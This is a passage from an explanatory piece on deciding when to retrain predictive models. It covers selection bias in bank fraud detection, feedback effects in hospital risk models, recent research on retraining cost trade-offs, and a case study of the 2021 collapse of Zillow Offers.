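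The random sample described earlier can prevent this. If the bank lets through a tenth of the payments it would have blocked and leaves the rest out of the training data, it will see about five frauds and 95 genuine payments. If it counts each of these 100 payments ten times during training, to stand for the ones it left out, the model learns the correct rate of 5%. At £200 each, the frauds cost about £1,000 a month. The bank should exclude payments too large to risk from the sample, though it will learn less about them.

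In hospitals the error can go the other way, because using a model successfully can distort the records on which it is retrained. If a model correctly warns that a patient is likely to die and doctors save the patient, the records show someone with alarming test results who survived. A model trained on those records will learn that such results are less dangerous than they are. Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this in 2023 with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two American health systems. With the models set to keep detecting 90% of cases, their specificity, the share of unaffected patients for whom they correctly raised no alarm, fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining. The size of the effect depends on how often doctors act on the warnings and how well the treatment works.

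Recent research on when to retrain mostly treats the decision as a comparison of costs. In 2023, Ananth Mahadevan and Michael Mathioudakis proposed a method that weighs the cost of retraining against the cost of answering questions with an outdated model. On real datasets, it retrained less often than methods that respond to drift alarms and was more accurate. In 2025, Florence Regol and colleagues described a method that forecasts how a model's performance will change and accounts for the forecast's uncertainty. It did better than earlier methods on seven datasets. The same year, Marco Zanotti found that models for forecasting retail sales could be retrained less often with little or no loss of accuracy.

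These results fit with the earlier point that drift alone is a poor reason to retrain, because an alarm doesn't show how much retraining would help. If retraining costs £60,000 and saves £500 a day, it pays for itself after 120 days. A bank that expects thieves to change their habits again within three months would do better with a temporary rule. But experiments like these normally use datasets that contain the right answer for every case, whatever the model decided. The bank doesn't have those answers for the payments it blocked, so it could use these methods to choose the best time to retrain and still train the model on misleading data.

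### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, had to make this kind of choice in 2021. Since 2018 it had been buying houses for cash through a programme called Zillow Offers, making minor repairs and reselling the houses a few months later. The programme could make money only if Zillow forecast the resale price well.

On 2 November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close the programme and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million for the third quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back. This is about $31,000 for each of the 9,680 houses it bought that quarter. Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million on houses it would take over in the fourth quarter.

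Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, said that house prices were far less predictable than the company had expected. Earlier in the year, houses had sold for more than Zillow forecast, but when price growth slowed in the summer, they sold for less. By his account, Zillow had relied on the false premise that it could forecast prices several months ahead.

Others blamed the way Zillow used its forecasts. The Wall Street Journal and Business Insider reported that the company had raised its offers in 2021 because it was buying too few houses. Shareholders who sued Zillow alleged that staff had added to the prices its model produced. Opendoor, a larger rival, bought more than 15,000 houses in the same quarter without a comparable write-down, which suggests that the market alone did not cause the loss. Zillow had also bought houses faster than contractors could repair them, so it held them longer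 and had to forecast further ahead.

A company that buys houses can lose money even if its price forecasts are right on average, because owners choose which offers to accept. Suppose it values half of all houses 5% too high and half 5% too low. If 60% of owners accept an offer that is too high and 20% accept one that is too low, three-quarters of the houses it buys are overpriced, and it overpays by 2.5% on average. A review of the model's accuracy on all houses would find no bias, so reviewers would have to look separately at the houses the company bought.

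The critics seem to be right about the immediate cause of the loss. Zillow raised its offers just as price growth was about to slow, which turned an ordinary forecasting error into a large loss. But Barton's explanation is better supported as a reason for leaving the business. Opendoor avoided Zillow's mistake in 2021 but still depended on forecasting prices, and a year later, when the market had weakened, it wrote down its houses by $573 million in a single quarter.

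Zillow had a reason to reassess this premise in the spring, when its houses sold for more than it had forecast, a profitable error. The Federal Reserve and OCC had noted ten years earlier that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. An alarm triggered only by losses would have missed the error. A limit on the size of the error in either direction could have prompted a review before Zillow began buying houses at its fastest rate.

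By November, retraining on the latest sales might have corrected the current estimates, but it would not have let the model predict the next turn in the market. Buying fewer houses would have limited the losses, but Zillow had planned to make its profit by buying in large numbers. Barton told investors that the company could have blamed unusual events and adjusted its models, but that it would be naive to expect no more such events. Zillow still had to sell about 18,000 houses that it owned or had agreed to buy, which took until well into 2022.
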